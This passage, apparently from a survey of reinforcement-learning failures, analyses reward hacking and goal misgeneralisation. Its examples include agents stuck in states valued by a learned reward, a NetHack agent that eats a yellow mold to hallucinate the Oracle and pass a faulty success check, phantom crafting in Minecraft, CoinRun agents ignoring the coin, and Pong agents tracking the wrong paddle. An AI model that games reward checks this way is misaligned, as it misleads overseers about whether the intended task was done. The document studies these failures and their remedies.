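Better timing and a hidden score display would not solve the problem of the reward pits, where people rewarded something because of what it might lead to. Marklund and colleagues analyse this problem mathematically. They distinguish terminal goals, which a person wants for their own sake, from instrumental goals, which a person wants as a means to something else. Someone who chooses vegetables over ice cream may like the taste or may only want to be healthy, and an observer can't tell which from the choice alone.

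The same ambiguity arises when someone compares two clips. A person may prefer the one in which the explorer stands near the key, because the key is likely to come next. The choice then depends on the *value* of the state where the clip ends, which is the future reward expected from that state, relative to the long-run average. The standard formula is based on the assumption that the choice depends only on reward within the clip, so the fitted model counts some of the expected future reward as already received.

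Marklund and colleagues construct a three-state example to show how much damage this can do. At each step in the common state, an attempt to leave succeeds with a small probability ε and takes the agent to the instrumental state. There, the agent can stay or move on to the terminal state, which always leads back to the common state. The true reward per step is 0 in the common state, −1 in the instrumental state and a large number M in the terminal state.

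Take M = 100 and ε = 0.01. An agent that always tries to move on spends an average of 100 steps in the common state, then one step in each of the others. It earns 100 − 1 = 99 points in 102 steps, or about 0.97 per step, the best possible result. Suppose a learned reward is correct except that it gives 5 instead of −1 in the instrumental state.

| Policy | True reward per step | Learned reward per step |
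|---|---|---|
| Always move on | 0.97 | 1.03 |
| Stay in the common state | 0 | 0 |
| Stay in the instrumental state | −1 | 5 |

An agent that maximises the learned reward stays in the instrumental state and gets the worst possible true result. The learned reward is still 20 times higher in the terminal state, but the agent can reach that state only once every 102 steps, so its 100 points average only about 1 point per step. Any reward above 0.99 in the instrumental state would keep the agent there.

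Marklund and colleagues use β to measure the error. A learned reward with β = 0.1 is equivalent to a mix of 90 percent true reward and 10 percent value. In the numerical example, the agent goes wrong once β exceeds about 0.02. They prove that, however small β is, the optimal policy for the learned reward does as badly as possible if M is large enough and ε is small enough.

They also prove that the usual method can produce this error in its most extreme form. Suppose people compare single steps from the same starting state, and choose according to the reward so far plus the value of the end state. The starting state's reward cancels out, so the choice depends only on the values of the two end states. With unlimited comparisons that link all the states, the fitted reward equals the value plus a constant. In the three-state example with ε = 0.01, an agent trained on this reward fails for any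 M above about 1.01. Longer clips contain more actual reward, so the fitted reward becomes a mixture of reward and value.

Rewarding the agent for the value of its current state is harmful because the agent can collect that reward repeatedly by standing still. Rewarding only increases in value and penalizing decreases would make the reward potential-based, so standing still would earn almost nothing.

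According to Marklund and colleagues, an environment is vulnerable when it has both high-reward states that an agent can't visit often and high-value states that it can visit often but that give much less reward than average. Their result about fitted rewards holds beyond the three-state example, but they caution that their result about small β does not, and they leave a more general version to future work. They also think their definition of the error is probably too strict for real systems, where a learned reward won't be an exact mixture of reward and value.

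### Whether foresight explains the ladder

Marklund and colleagues present the ladder in Montezuma's Revenge as an instance of this problem. By their account, an agent that has completed the level cannot go back to the goal for more reward, but it can stand on the top rung any number of times. Standing there earns no points, which is the lowest possible score.

Marklund and colleagues say that Private Eye is a separate phenomenon, because the model there seems to reward almost catching the suspect. A missed jump is a failed attempt that looks like a successful one, whereas the agent does have to pass through the top rung of the ladder. But the explanations with the researchers' videos are nearly the same for both games. In each, the model rewards an action that seems to lead to success but doesn't, so the two may be less distinct than Marklund and colleagues suggest.

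Human foresight is also a doubtful explanation for the reward on the ladder. The frozen models apparently came from runs in which the program compared the clips, since Ibarz and colleagues chose the best of several runs and had only one run per game with human comparisons. The program compared clips only by the points earned within them, so its choices did not reflect any expectation about the key. These runs may also have included the automatic comparisons, which ranked any clip of the expert, including one on the ladder, above any clip of the agent. If so, some foresight may have entered that way. Otherwise, imprecise timing is the more likely explanation.

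Christiano and colleagues had seen something similar in their robotics experiments. After a program had made 1,400 comparisons, training on the learned reward worked slightly better than training on the true one. They suggested that the model had given positive reward to all behaviour that typically comes before high reward. So a model can learn to reward means even if the judge considers only ends, and at first this may look like an improvement.

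The cause determines whether more feedback will help. If the model has misplaced a reward in time, further comparisons by the same judge can correct it, as they did with the program. If people really prefer clips of the agent on the ladder, further comparisons will reinforce the error. The reward pits are therefore better evidence for the theory of Marklund and colleagues than the ladder is. The contractors were told to judge only what they saw happen in a clip, but still favoured clips that looked promising.

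A possible remedy is to change the formula instead of the instructions. *Choice Between Partial Trajectories* (Marklund and Van Roy, 2024) assumes that people judge a clip by its rewards plus the value they attach to its final state. It shows that an agent can then infer what a person wants even if the person is wrong about how to get it. No one has yet combined this approach with the Atari experiments, and Marklund and colleagues concede that separating means from ends perfectly may be too difficult. In their three-state example with M = 100, a method that removed 97 percent of the value from the learned reward would still leave the agent stuck in the instrumental state.

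## NetHack and Minecraft: false signs of success accepted by the reward function

The reward models that Ibarz and colleagues froze gave points for actions that only looked like success. Handwritten reward functions can have the same fault. In the dungeon game NetHack, an agent earned the reward for finding a character called the Oracle by hallucinating one. In the building game Minecraft, an agent earned rewards for items it had not really crafted.

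### Rewards calculated from appearances

Many environments calculate the reward r from the observation o that the agent receives, not from the full state of the game. Klissarov, D'Oro and colleagues (2023), in *Motif*, write this as

r = R(o)

Any reward function based only on observations gives the same reward to two states that produce the same observation. Suppose one state is real success, the other is an imitation, and each earns 50 points. If an agent can reach real success in 10 percent of episodes and the imitation in 30 percent, pursuing real success earns an average of 5 points per episode and pursuing the imitation earns 15. The agent therefore earns more reward by pursuing the imitation. Increasing the reward for success would not help, because both averages would rise by the same factor.

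A reward function can also read only part of the observation and so fail to distinguish states that differ elsewhere on the screen. In NetHack, the status line at the bottom of the screen showed that the agent was hallucinating, but the success check only tested whether a nearby character looked like the Oracle.

### Rewarding NetHack messages

In the Oracle task, the agent receives 50 points for finding the Oracle and nothing before that. The Oracle is more than five levels down, in one of the dungeon's two branches, and the agent must survive increasingly dangerous monsters to reach it. According to Klissarov and colleagues, no earlier method had made meaningful progress on this task without human demonstrations.

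The Motif method adds an intrinsic reward based on a language model's general knowledge. On 10 to 20 percent of its screens, NetHack displays a short message such as "The door opens." Motif's developers collected messages from games played by an existing agent at different stages of its training, and formed 500,000 pairs. For each pair, they prompted Llama 2, a language model with 70 billion parameters, to describe NetHack, analyse the two messages, and then choose the one that showed better play, or neither. They then trained a small network to predict these choices, using the formula that Christiano and colleagues had used for video clips.

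Before using this network's output as a reward, the researchers set values below the median to zero and divided the rest by N³, where N is the number of times the same message has appeared in the episode. A message that earns 1 point the first time therefore earns 1/8 the second time and 1/27 the third. Even if the agent triggered it forever, the total would be about 1.2 points, so the agent cannot keep scoring from one message as the CoastRunners boat did from three targets. When the researchers left out this division, agents got stuck in loops, trying to use armour and weapons that the available actions did not let them use.

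Messages about opened doors, moved boulders and killed monsters earned some of the highest rewards. An open door is useful only for what may lie behind it, so Motif often rewards means instead of ends. Agents trained only on this reward still achieved higher game scores than agents trained on the score itself.

### Hallucinating the Oracle

When the researchers combined Motif's reward with the task reward, the agents succeeded in about 30 percent of episodes, averaged over ten training runs. (A 2026 retelling by Dharna and colleagues gives 40 percent.) But when the researchers looked at how the agents played, they found that the agents almost never left the first level.

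The agent had learned to stay alive there, often for thousands of turns, until a monster called a yellow mold appeared. It killed the mold and immediately ate the corpse, which causes hallucinations. During hallucinations, the game draws monsters as random other creatures. The agent then approached another monster and did not attack it, even if the monster attacked first. If the agent survived and was still hallucinating when the monster looked like the Oracle, the environment marked the task complete.

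An example with invented numbers shows why the agent got more reward by being peaceful. Suppose a monster's appearance changes every turn and is equally likely to be any of 400 creatures. If the agent kills the monster after 10 turns, there is about a 2.5 percent chance that the monster has looked like the Oracle at least once. If the agent leaves it alone for 200 turns, the chance is about 39 percent.

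Motif's reward may also have encouraged the meal. Two of the messages it rewarded most offer the player a corpse to eat, either a sewer rat or a rothe, a cow-like monster. An agent that had learned to accept such offers would sooner or later have eaten a yellow mold. Klissarov and colleagues do not make this connection, but it would explain how the agent came across such an unlikely sequence.

### What changed when the reward changed

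Agents trained on the task reward alone did not find the trick, and agents with a novelty bonus, such as random network distillation, did not make meaningful progress. The researchers also tried giving every message the same value instead of asking a language model, but this did not work either. The language model's preferences therefore seem to have enabled the agents to find the exploit.

The researchers also reworded the prompt, keeping much the same meaning but asking the language model to comment on uncertainty and to choose the message more likely to show "improvement with respect to the goal". With this prompt, the agent learned to go down the dungeon and find the real Oracle, although the faulty check was still in place. On the task of maximising the game's score, the rewording made no significant difference.

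Finally, the researchers corrected the check so that finding the Oracle counted only if the agent was not hallucinating. Agents trained with Motif still succeeded, but less often. This result is the best evidence that the method could teach the intended task. It also suggests that the agents had preferred hallucinating an Oracle because it was easier than reaching one.

### Misalignment by composition

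Klissarov and colleagues call this "misalignment by composition", meaning that an agent can learn misaligned behaviour from two rewards combined, even though training on either one alone leads to aligned behaviour. They think the same could happen elsewhere, for example in chat agents.

This is possible in principle. In the following invented example, each reward alone favours an acceptable policy, but their sum favours an exploit.

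| Policy | First reward | Second reward | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Play safely | 10 | 0 | 10 |
| Explore the dungeon | 0 | 10 | 10 |
| Use an exploit | 8 | 8 | 16 |

The Oracle task fits this pattern poorly. The task reward gave 50 points for either a real or a hallucinated Oracle, so even with this reward alone, any agent that could hallucinate an Oracle more often than it could reach one would earn more from the exploit. Agents trained only on this reward behaved acceptably only in that they learned almost nothing about the task.

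The reward weights support the same conclusion. The researchers multiplied the task reward by 10 and Motif's reward by 0.1, so one success was worth 500 points, while a message one standard deviation better than average was worth 0.1 the first time it appeared. An agent would need thousands of such messages to make up for one missed success. Once the agent had found both routes, its choice would have depended mostly on which one satisfied the check more often.

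A more natural explanation is that the task reward was faulty from the start, and Motif made the agent good enough at NetHack to discover the fault. Correcting the check ruled out the exploit without any change to Motif's reward. A further test would be to take an agent that already hallucinates Oracles and keep training it on the task reward alone. If it kept hallucinating, combining the two rewards would matter for finding the exploit but not for making it worthwhile.

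The result with the reworded prompt shows that the combination of rewards did matter for finding the exploit. A slightly different intrinsic reward led the agent to the real Oracle first, and it then had a working strategy to improve. Misalignment by composition is also a useful warning about testing, because someone who trained a separate agent on each reward would have seen no sign of trouble with the Oracle check.

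NetHack's usual rewards may not lead to aligned behaviour even when used alone. The player starts with a pet, and killing it earns points. Agents trained on the game's score killed their pets 99.4 percent of the time, compared with about 33 percent for agents trained only on Motif's reward.

### Learning Minecraft from videos

In Minecraft, players collect materials and craft them into tools, which they need to collect better materials. Baker, Akkaya and colleagues (2022), in *Video PreTraining (VPT)*, trained agents to do this with the same screen, keyboard and mouse controls that people use. Trial and error makes no progress with these controls, because even an agent already facing a tree has to hold down the attack button for 60 steps in a row to get a single log.

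The researchers therefore began with human play, recording the key presses and mouse movements of people paid to play for about 2,000 hours. They trained a network to infer each action from the images before and after it, and used this network to label the actions in 70,000 hours of online videos. They then trained a policy, which they called the foundation model, to imitate the players in the videos.

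Next, they trained this policy by reinforcement learning to obtain a diamond pickaxe within ten minutes, which usually takes a proficient player more than 20. The agent earned points for each item along the way. The first crafting table, wooden pickaxe, stone pickaxe and furnace were worth 1 point each, and an iron pickaxe was worth 4. Each diamond pickaxe was worth 8, with no limit on the number.

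Baker and colleagues knew that such rewards could mislead the agent. The quickest way to earn points for cobblestone, for example, is to dig straight down after making a wooden pickaxe. But this leaves behind the crafting table, which the agent needs to make a stone pickaxe.

### Phantom crafting

Dharna and colleagues describe a worse problem with these rewards. In Minecraft's recipe book, a player can click on an item to lay out its ingredients in a crafting grid. If the player then closes the inventory before the grid fills up, the item appears in the inventory although the player has not crafted it or used any materials. The player cannot use the item, and the game does not count it as crafted, but the reward function counted it as obtained.

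The agent learned to collect the reward for a crafting table in this way. It then had no working table on which to make the wooden pickaxe it needed to mine stone for better tools.

Only one table could earn a reward, which probably made this harder to unlearn. If an agent had already collected the point for a phantom table, crafting a real one would earn nothing by itself. The agent would have to discover the real table's value through the pickaxe that came later.

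An agent that almost never manages the next step, making a pickaxe, has little reason to craft a real table instead of faking one. Suppose that faking a table is 100 actions quicker. Baker and colleagues used a discount factor of γ = 0.999, so the delay reduces the real table's point to about 0.905. Proficient players take about 420 more actions to get from a table to wooden tools, so the pickaxe's point would come about 520 actions after the phantom table's and be worth about 0.594. If the agent either stops at a phantom table or continues from a real one, and only these two items count, the real table yields more expected reward when the agent makes the pickaxe in more than about 16 percent of attempts.

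This fits the behavior of a second version of the policy, the early-game model, which did not fall into the trap. Dharna and colleagues describe it as trained only on the first few minutes of human play, but according to Baker and colleagues, it was the foundation model further trained on videos of players starting a new game. It therefore had the same broad training, plus more on the first steps. Before any reinforcement learning, this extra training made it craft 2.5 times as many tables as the foundation model and 5.5 times as many items overall.

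After reinforcement learning, the early-game model made an iron pickaxe in more than 80 percent of episodes and a diamond pickaxe in 2.5 percent. People with the same goal made them in 57 and 12 percent of episodes, respectively. Dharna and colleagues report that the researchers think an agent with these skills might rediscover the glitch but would abandon it, because a phantom item would keep it from getting the larger rewards that come later.

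The early-game model also needed help to keep its skills. During reinforcement learning, the researchers penalised it for moving away from the actions the pretrained model would have chosen. Without this penalty, it learned only to obtain logs, planks, sticks and crafting tables. Baker and colleagues think it forgot how to make pickaxes while it was practising the earlier steps.

### Two accounts of the same failure

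The two papers disagree about how far the foundation model got. Dharna and colleagues say that phantom crafting was, in the researchers' opinion, the main reason it failed to learn even what it needed for a pickaxe. Baker and colleagues report that it learned everything up to mining iron ore and making furnaces but failed to smelt the ore, which they attribute to the policy being too unlikely to try smelting. Mining iron ore requires a stone pickaxe, which is made at a crafting table, so the agent in that experiment must have had a working table.

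The later account may describe an earlier experiment. Or the agent may have crafted real tables but phantom furnaces, which would have earned a point but been useless for smelting. This is only a guess, but it would mostly reconcile the two accounts.

The later account has some authority because Jeff Clune co-wrote both papers. But it gives no figures for how often the agent used the glitch, and Baker and colleagues ran each training experiment only once. The evidence that the glitch existed is therefore much stronger than the evidence for its effect on the results. Either the glitch did not work for every item or the agent did not learn to use it for every item, because unlimited phantom diamond pickaxes at 8 points each would have earned far more than the foundation model's score of about 13 points.

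### Whether prior knowledge prevents exploits

Dharna and colleagues argue that agents that have learned from people still use such tricks, despite the hope that they would pick up people's understanding of what the rewards are for. They also argue that the knowledge in large pretrained models can "supercharge" the exploits. An agent that knows more about a game can reach more of it, including the parts where the reward function is wrong.

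In NetHack, only agents guided by a language model found the hallucination trick. Agents guided by the largest of three language models succeeded at the original Oracle task much more consistently than those guided by the two smaller ones. Since that task also counted hallucinated Oracles as successes, the largest model probably led to more cheating.

But the language model only compared pairs of messages before the agent's training began, and the researchers did not ask it for new judgements while the agent learned. It was not shown the agent eating the mold or asked whether the Oracle was real. The agent's policy had learned from rewards and had no knowledge of language from which to work out what an Oracle was. The case shows that knowledge from a language model can make an agent more capable without making its goal clearer. It is weak evidence of what a language model would do if it played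 the game itself or judged whether the agent had succeeded.

In Minecraft, human knowledge could both enable an exploit and remove the incentive to use it. An agent without this knowledge never learned to collect logs reliably, so it could not profit from a glitch in the recipe book. The foundation model had learned enough to use the recipe book but apparently too little to benefit from a real crafting table. The early-game model had enough practice to progress further, and the glitch then offered no advantage.

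More skill helped there because a phantom table earns 1 point and gives up many others, whereas a hallucinated Oracle earns the task's full reward. A more skilled NetHack agent would prefer the real Oracle only if it could reach it more reliably than it could hallucinate one, and the same skills might improve both. Designers therefore can't count on greater skill to end this kind of exploit, and have to correct the reward function's check for success.

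Researchers may not notice that a reward function needs correcting while their agents are weak. Earlier agents had failed at NetHack's Oracle task without exposing the fault, and later agents' 30 percent success rate looked like a breakthrough until the researchers examined how the agents had achieved it.

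## CoinRun and Keys and Chests: objects that stood in for the goal in training

In NetHack and Minecraft, the reward functions gave points for things that only looked like success. An agent can also learn the wrong thing from a correct reward function. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) describe their paper, *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, as the first to demonstrate this in deep reinforcement learning. They trained agents on versions of Procgen, a set of arcade-style games with randomly generated levels, and then moved an object or changed the number of objects.

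### Moving the coin

In CoinRun, the agent starts at the left of a level and has to get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. The only reward is 10 points for reaching the coin, which also ends the level. Langosco and colleagues trained agents for 200 million steps on 100,000 levels, always with the coin at the far right, next to a wall. They then tested the agents on levels with the coin in a random reachable place. The agents still avoided enemies and obstacles, but they generally ran past the coin to the end of the level. Agents trained with different random seeds did the same.

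An agent that just runs to the right will pick up many coins by accident, so its failure rate means little without a comparison. In *CoinRun*, Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023) repeated the experiment and tested their agent on 50,000 levels. It got the moved coin in 59.13 percent of them, while a program that moved and jumped to the right at random got it in 55.50 percent. The trained agent may have done slightly better only because it was better at staying alive. In one level, it kept jumping against the right-hand wall with the coin in view behind it.

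Langosco and colleagues used a different baseline, which was how often an agent that could not see the coin would hit it by chance. Their agents hit the coin somewhat more often than that, so it may have weakly influenced them.

The researchers also trained agents with the coin in a random place in some of the levels. When just 2 percent of the levels were randomized this way, or about 2,000 out of 100,000, the agents missed the coin much less often, and randomizing a larger share reduced the misses further. The reward function was the same throughout.

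### What the training levels leave open

The coin was always at the right-hand end of the level, so agents earned the same reward whether they looked for the coin or simply ran to the right. Longer training would not have favoured either behaviour, and neither would more levels with the coin in the same place. In *Understanding RL Vision*, Hilton, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) trained agents on different numbers of such CoinRun levels. Agents trained on 100 levels completed about 63 percent of new ones, and agents trained on 100,000 completed over 99 percent. The varied layouts taught the agents to cope with unfamiliar obstacles, but gave them no way to tell whether the goal was the coin or the end of the level.

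When the rewards fit two solutions equally well, which one the agent learns depends on inductive bias, the tendency of a network and its training method to find some solutions more easily than others. Langosco and colleagues expect agents to favour a proxy that uses simpler features or gives more frequent feedback than the intended goal. Running to the right is probably easier to learn because the agent can press the same direction most of the time and doesn't need to recognise a coin.

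In one maze experiment, a mouse learned to find cheese that was always in the upper right corner. When the cheese was elsewhere, the mouse still went to the corner. Other mice trained with the cheese at random positions in a region around the corner. They continued to rely on location until the region was quite large, even though the corner was no longer a perfect guide to the reward.

In a second maze, the agent could not use location to find its target. It learned to reach a yellow diagonal line, and then had to choose between a yellow gem and a red diagonal line. It went to the gem in 89 percent of 102 trials. This is a failure only if the designer wanted the agent to collect lines of any colour, and nothing in the training levels indicated whether that was the aim.

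In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) trained 108 agents to reach coloured shapes in small mazes and found that shape usually mattered more than colour. Crosses had an especially strong effect, and the colour black had the weakest. Both teams used convolutional networks, a standard type for images, so the preference for colour or shape must also depend on details such as the objects and how they are drawn.

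### Keys collected beyond need

In the first maze and in CoinRun, the agent learned to go to a place that happened to coincide with the goal, whereas in Keys and Chests it learned to collect keys, which were useful. The agent moves through a maze, picks up keys by touching them, and uses up one key for each chest it opens. Only opening a chest earns a reward. Langosco and colleagues trained agents with twice as many chests as keys, and tested them with twice as many keys as chests.

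In the test mazes, the agents went out of their way to collect every key before opening the last chest, although half the keys were useless. Occasionally an agent spent the rest of the episode trying to reach the keys displayed in the top right corner of the screen. This display was an inventory of the keys the agent was already carrying, but the agent apparently mistook them for more keys to collect.

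The scarcer object limits how many chests an agent can open. With 3 keys and 10 chests, each key lets the agent open one more chest, so collecting as many keys as possible works well. With 10 keys and 3 chests, any key after the third is worthless.

The learning method may explain why the agents pursued keys that earned no reward. Each agent had a critic, which estimated future reward, and an actor, which chose actions. Training strengthens actions that turn out better than the critic's estimate. When keys are scarce, picking one up makes a reward much more likely, so the critic's estimate rises and training strengthens the actions that led to the key. By the time the agent opens a chest, the estimate already includes the expected reward, so training does less to strengthen opening chests. Langosco and colleagues did not test this explanation, but they suggest that the agents learned to collect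 keys because keys provide more frequent feedback than chests.

The critic's estimate of the value of keys would have been accurate in training, where keys were valuable. The reward was also correct, unlike the learned rewards that included people's expectations about the future as if they were points already earned. The problem was that the agent kept seeking keys after they had lost their value.

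The habit may also persist despite some contrary experience, because it reduces the agent's discounted reward so little. Suppose collecting seven useless keys takes 140 steps. With the discount factor Langosco and colleagues used, γ = 0.999, the delay reduces the value of the remaining chests by only 13 percent if the agent still has time to open them.

Shah and colleagues found a similar habit in a game where an agent earns points for apples and loses them when monsters catch it. Shields earn no points, but they protect the agent from monsters. In training episodes of 25 steps, monsters were almost always present, so collecting shields made sense. In test episodes of 200 steps, the agent often destroyed all the monsters and kept collecting shields, which left it with fewer apples. Agents trained on 100-step episodes had experienced the game without monsters, and they stopped seeking shields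 once the monsters were gone.

### How the networks represent the coin and the cheese

Langosco and colleagues tested whether the coin mattered to the CoinRun critic by comparing its value estimates for 950 images from different stages of levels, with and without a visible coin. The estimates were much higher near the end of the level, and the coin made no discernible difference. Maps of which pixels influenced the critic highlighted the end wall at least as much as the coin.

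This suggests the agent might have learned to go to the wall. The researchers tested this by letting it pass through the wall. In all 114 cases where the agent reached the wall, it went through and kept moving right, although the critic's value estimate was highest just before the wall. The actor and the critic had therefore learned different proxies for the coin.

Hilton and colleagues had earlier found that their CoinRun agent detected coins, and that seeing one raised its critic's estimate of the chance of success. But the detection was unreliable. When a curved, yellow-brown background shape appeared next to a wall, the network misidentified it as a coin, and the estimate rose from 95 to 98 percent for one step. The coin was always at the end of the level, so their result doesn't rule out that the agent would ignore a coin elsewhere.

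Hilton and colleagues also edited their network to make it worse at detecting buzzsaws. The agent then failed 12.76 percent of levels because of buzzsaws, up from 0.37 percent, while its other failures hardly changed. This is strong evidence that the buzzsaw detector affected the agent's actions. They did not report a similar edit for the coin, so there is less reason to think the agent used the coin to decide where to go.

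The evidence is better for the mazes. *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (Mini, Grietzer and colleagues, 2023) tested a mouse that Langosco and colleagues had trained with the cheese in a 5-by-5 area at the top right. The mouse had to choose between a path to the cheese and a path to the corner, and it reached the cheese in 71.4 percent of 5,000 mazes. Three measures of distance, such as how far the cheese was from the fork in the path, predicted its choice 82.4 percent of the time. The mouse was more likely to go to the cheese when the cheese was close.

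About halfway through the network, the researchers found that eleven of the 128 channels tracked the position of the cheese. They replaced the activity in these channels with activity recorded in another maze. If the cheese was in a different place in the other maze, the mouse's most likely move at the fork changed in 40 percent of 200 mazes. If the cheese was in the same place, it changed in 11 percent. Setting one value in one of these channels, out of 32,768 values at that point in the network, was often enough to send the mouse to a chosen part of the maze.

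So this mouse had learned both to go to the corner and to go to cheese, and the layout of the maze influenced which it did. Editing the channels gave only partial control over where it went. Places far from the route to the top right corner were harder to target, and moving the actual cheese worked better, so other parts of the network must also have tracked the cheese.

### Whether the agent has a goal at all

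An agent like this may not have a goal in any rich sense. It is a network that turns images into button presses, and "go right" is an observer's summary of its behaviour. Langosco and colleagues accept that other summaries may fit, and offer a test of whether behaviour is directed at a goal. They compare how probable the agent's path would be if it were heading for some target with how probable it would be if it were following a simple fixed rule, such as turning left whenever there is a wall ahead. They define goal misgeneralisation as cases where the agent earns little reward in new situations and its paths are, on average, more probable if it is heading for a target than if it is following a rule.

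Langosco and colleagues tried this on a 20-by-20 grid with paths they had constructed themselves. The probability that a path came from a goal-directed agent was more than 0.99 for one that led efficiently to the target's old position, but only 0.07 for one that wandered at random. The definition therefore works in clear cases, but they concede that the calculation quickly becomes impractical in larger environments, and they did not carry it out for CoinRun.

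Shah and colleagues avoid the problem with a less demanding definition, which requires only that an agent's behaviour be consistent with a goal. The agent doesn't have to desire the goal or represent it internally. Under this definition, it is reasonable to say that the CoinRun agent pursued the end of the level, but that description is less useful for predicting its behaviour. The critic and actor had separate proxies, and nobody could have known which one the agent would follow until the researchers made the wall passable.

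Langosco and colleagues consider this failure a form of distribution shift, in which learned systems tend to fail on inputs unlike those in training. They still think it is worth distinguishing from a loss of skills, because an agent that has lost its skills can do harm only by accident, while one that still has them can use them to bring about bad outcomes. In a presentation of the work, they compare moving the coin with changing the contrast of the CoinRun image, which they give as an example of lost capability.

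Shah and colleagues make the distinction stricter by requiring that the agent be capable of the intended task, meaning that it could do the task after a little extra training. The CoinRun agent probably meets this condition. Armstrong and colleagues trained an agent for another 100,000 steps, 0.05 percent of the original number, using a better estimate of the reward. It then got the coin in 71.70 percent of levels, compared with 59.13 percent for the standard agent. It still missed more than a quarter of the coins, so the evidence is not conclusive.

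### Training on levels that separate the two goals

The most direct remedy is to include training levels where the proxy and the intended goal lead to different behaviour, as Langosco and colleagues did with their randomly placed coins. Surprisingly few of these levels were enough, given how little reward an agent would lose by always running right. At the rate Armstrong and colleagues found, it would still get the coin in roughly 59 percent of the altered levels. If 2 percent of levels were altered, it would lose only about 0.8 percent of its possible reward.

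Other games need more altered levels. In *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025) built three small grid games and varied the share of levels that separated the two goals. In a maze where the cheese usually lay on a dish, ordinary training taught the agent to go to the cheese if about 1 percent of levels placed the two apart. In a maze where the cheese was usually in the corner, and in a version of Keys and Chests, about 10 percent of levels had to separate the goals.

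Abdel Sadek and colleagues explain why ordinary training can fail even when some levels reveal the mistake. Suppose every level is worth 1 point and the cheese is away from the corner in 1 level out of 100. A mouse that always goes to the corner earns an average of at least 0.99. Training is never perfect, and if it stops within 0.01 points of the best possible average, it can produce this mouse. The researchers prove a general version of this result, which shows that ordinary training may produce the wrong goal but doesn't show that it will.

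Their remedy changes the objective. An agent's regret in a level is the difference between the best possible return there and the return the agent actually gets:

regret = best possible return − agent's return

The mouse that goes to the corner has a regret of 0 in most levels, but a regret of 1 in a level where it misses the cheese. If a second program, the adversary, always chooses the training levels with the highest regret, the mouse will train almost entirely on levels where going to the corner earns nothing. This method, called minimax regret, is meant to make the agent's worst-case regret as small as possible.

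In principle, a policy that can see the whole level can play every level optimally, so the smallest worst-case regret is 0. A policy within 0.01 of that minimum scores, on average, at most 0.01 points below the best possible under any mix of the available levels. The researchers' proof applies to an ideal version of the method, and it requires that the training program can produce levels that separate the goals and that the reward is correct in those levels.

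In practice, the adversary can't identify the levels with the highest regret with certainty. The researchers tested two methods. The simpler one stores levels where the agent seems to be doing badly and trains on them repeatedly. The more advanced one also makes small random changes to these levels. When the cheese was outside the corner in only 1 percent of the original levels, both methods taught the mouse to find it, while ordinary training did not. When the researchers gave the more advanced method the true best return for each level, it worked in all three games at every share above zero that they tested, down to 1 level in 100,000.

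When the best possible return in a level is unknown, the program has to estimate it from the highest return the agent has ever had there. This went wrong in Keys and Chests, where the more advanced method did worse than ordinary training. For example, suppose a level has three chests and the agent has never opened more than one of them. If it now opens one every time, its estimated regret is 0, although its true regret is 2. The adversary will then discard the level that would have taught the agent the most.

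In the main experiments, changes to an ordinary level could not make it separate the goals, so the adversary could only use separating levels that had already appeared by chance. When the researchers allowed changes that created separating levels, the more advanced method succeeded even if the original set had none.

### Choosing between goals after training

Armstrong and colleagues wanted the agent to learn the intended goal without any rewards from the new levels. Their algorithm, ACE, took images from 50 levels where the coin had been moved and compared them with rewarded and unrewarded situations from the original training. It produced two possible reward functions, one for reaching the end and one for getting the coin. A person then chose between them by looking at a typical image for each, and the agent trained on the chosen reward. This agent got the coin in 71.70 percent of levels.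 An agent trained on the average of both rewards, with no human choice, got it in 65.42 percent.

These are real improvements over the standard agent, but they do not quite justify the paper's claim to have solved the problem in CoinRun. The algorithm belongs to Aligned AI, a company where some of the researchers worked, and the paper does not explain it in enough detail for others to repeat the experiment.

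Another option is to edit the trained network, as Mini and colleagues did with the mouse. *Can we change the goals of a toy RL agent* describes attempts to do this in Craftax, a two-dimensional game similar to Minecraft. Attempts to redirect the agent through its internal representations of intermediate goals had little success. Retraining only a few of the network's weights worked better, and revealed small groups of weights that determined which rewards the agent pursued.

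Retraining may not remove an old goal completely. Brown and Young trained many of their agents on two goals, one after the other, and the agents still tended to seek out features of the first goal after they had learned the second. If the two goals shared a feature, such as colour, agents valued that feature more and learned less about the new feature. They also developed a method that predicts an agent's preferences from its training history, which could help designers choose a better order of training. They did not test preferences for a direction, but if those persist in the same way, an agent that has learned to run right may keep some of that tendency even after it learns to get the coin.

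## Pong and Sonic: right moves learned from the wrong part of the screen

In CoinRun, the agent went to the wrong place once the coin had moved. An agent can also make the right moves by watching the wrong thing on the screen, if that thing always changes along with the right one. Researchers call this shortcut learning, and it can't be detected from a high score. They had trained agents on Pong, one of the simplest Atari games, for about a decade before anyone reported that the agents might not be watching the ball.

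### The opponent's paddle

In Pong, two paddles hit a ball back and forth, and a player scores when the other misses. The agent controls the right-hand paddle and a simple program controls the left-hand one. The program moves its paddle down when the ball is below it and up when the ball is above it, so the paddle follows the ball with a short delay.

Delfosse, Sztwiertnia and colleagues (2024), in *Interpretable Concept Bottlenecks to Align Reinforcement Learning Agents*, had a random agent play Pong for 100,000 frames and recorded the heights of the ball and the opponent's paddle every ten frames. The two heights had a correlation of 0.996, where 1 would be a perfect match. An agent that stays level with the opponent's paddle is therefore nearly always level with the ball. The researchers add that the ball flickers, which may make the paddle the more reliable guide.

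The researchers discovered the problem by using a type of agent whose decisions a person can read. One of these agents based its moves on the vertical distance between the two paddles and largely ignored the ball. The researchers then tested agents trained on ordinary Pong in two altered versions of the game. In one, the opponent is invisible but keeps playing. In the other, the opponent stands still after returning the ball and moves again only when the agent has hit the ball back.

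With the opponent invisible, both the readable agents and ordinary deep networks did about as badly as random play. But a network might fail this test simply because it has never seen a screen with only one paddle. The version with the stationary opponent is a better test, since everything stays visible and only the relation between the opponent's paddle and the ball changes. Suppose the opponent hits the ball at a height of 100 pixels and the ball reaches the agent's side at 160. In ordinary Pong, the opponent's paddle has moved to about 160 by then. In the altered version it is still at 100, so an agent that copies it misses by 60 pixels with a paddle 16 pixels tall.

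Delfosse, Blüml and colleagues (2024) report scores for this version in *HackAtari*, a collection of altered Atari games. They trained agents with PPO, a widely used algorithm that improves the policy in small steps. The agents won ordinary Pong by an average of 16.0 points but lost by 12.6 when the opponent stood still. Agents trained on the altered version won it by 18.1, so the algorithm can learn it. Random play loses by about 20, so the agents trained on ordinary Pong still returned some balls. They may have relied a little on the ball's position, or the stationary paddle may have been a good enough guide when the ball flew nearly level.

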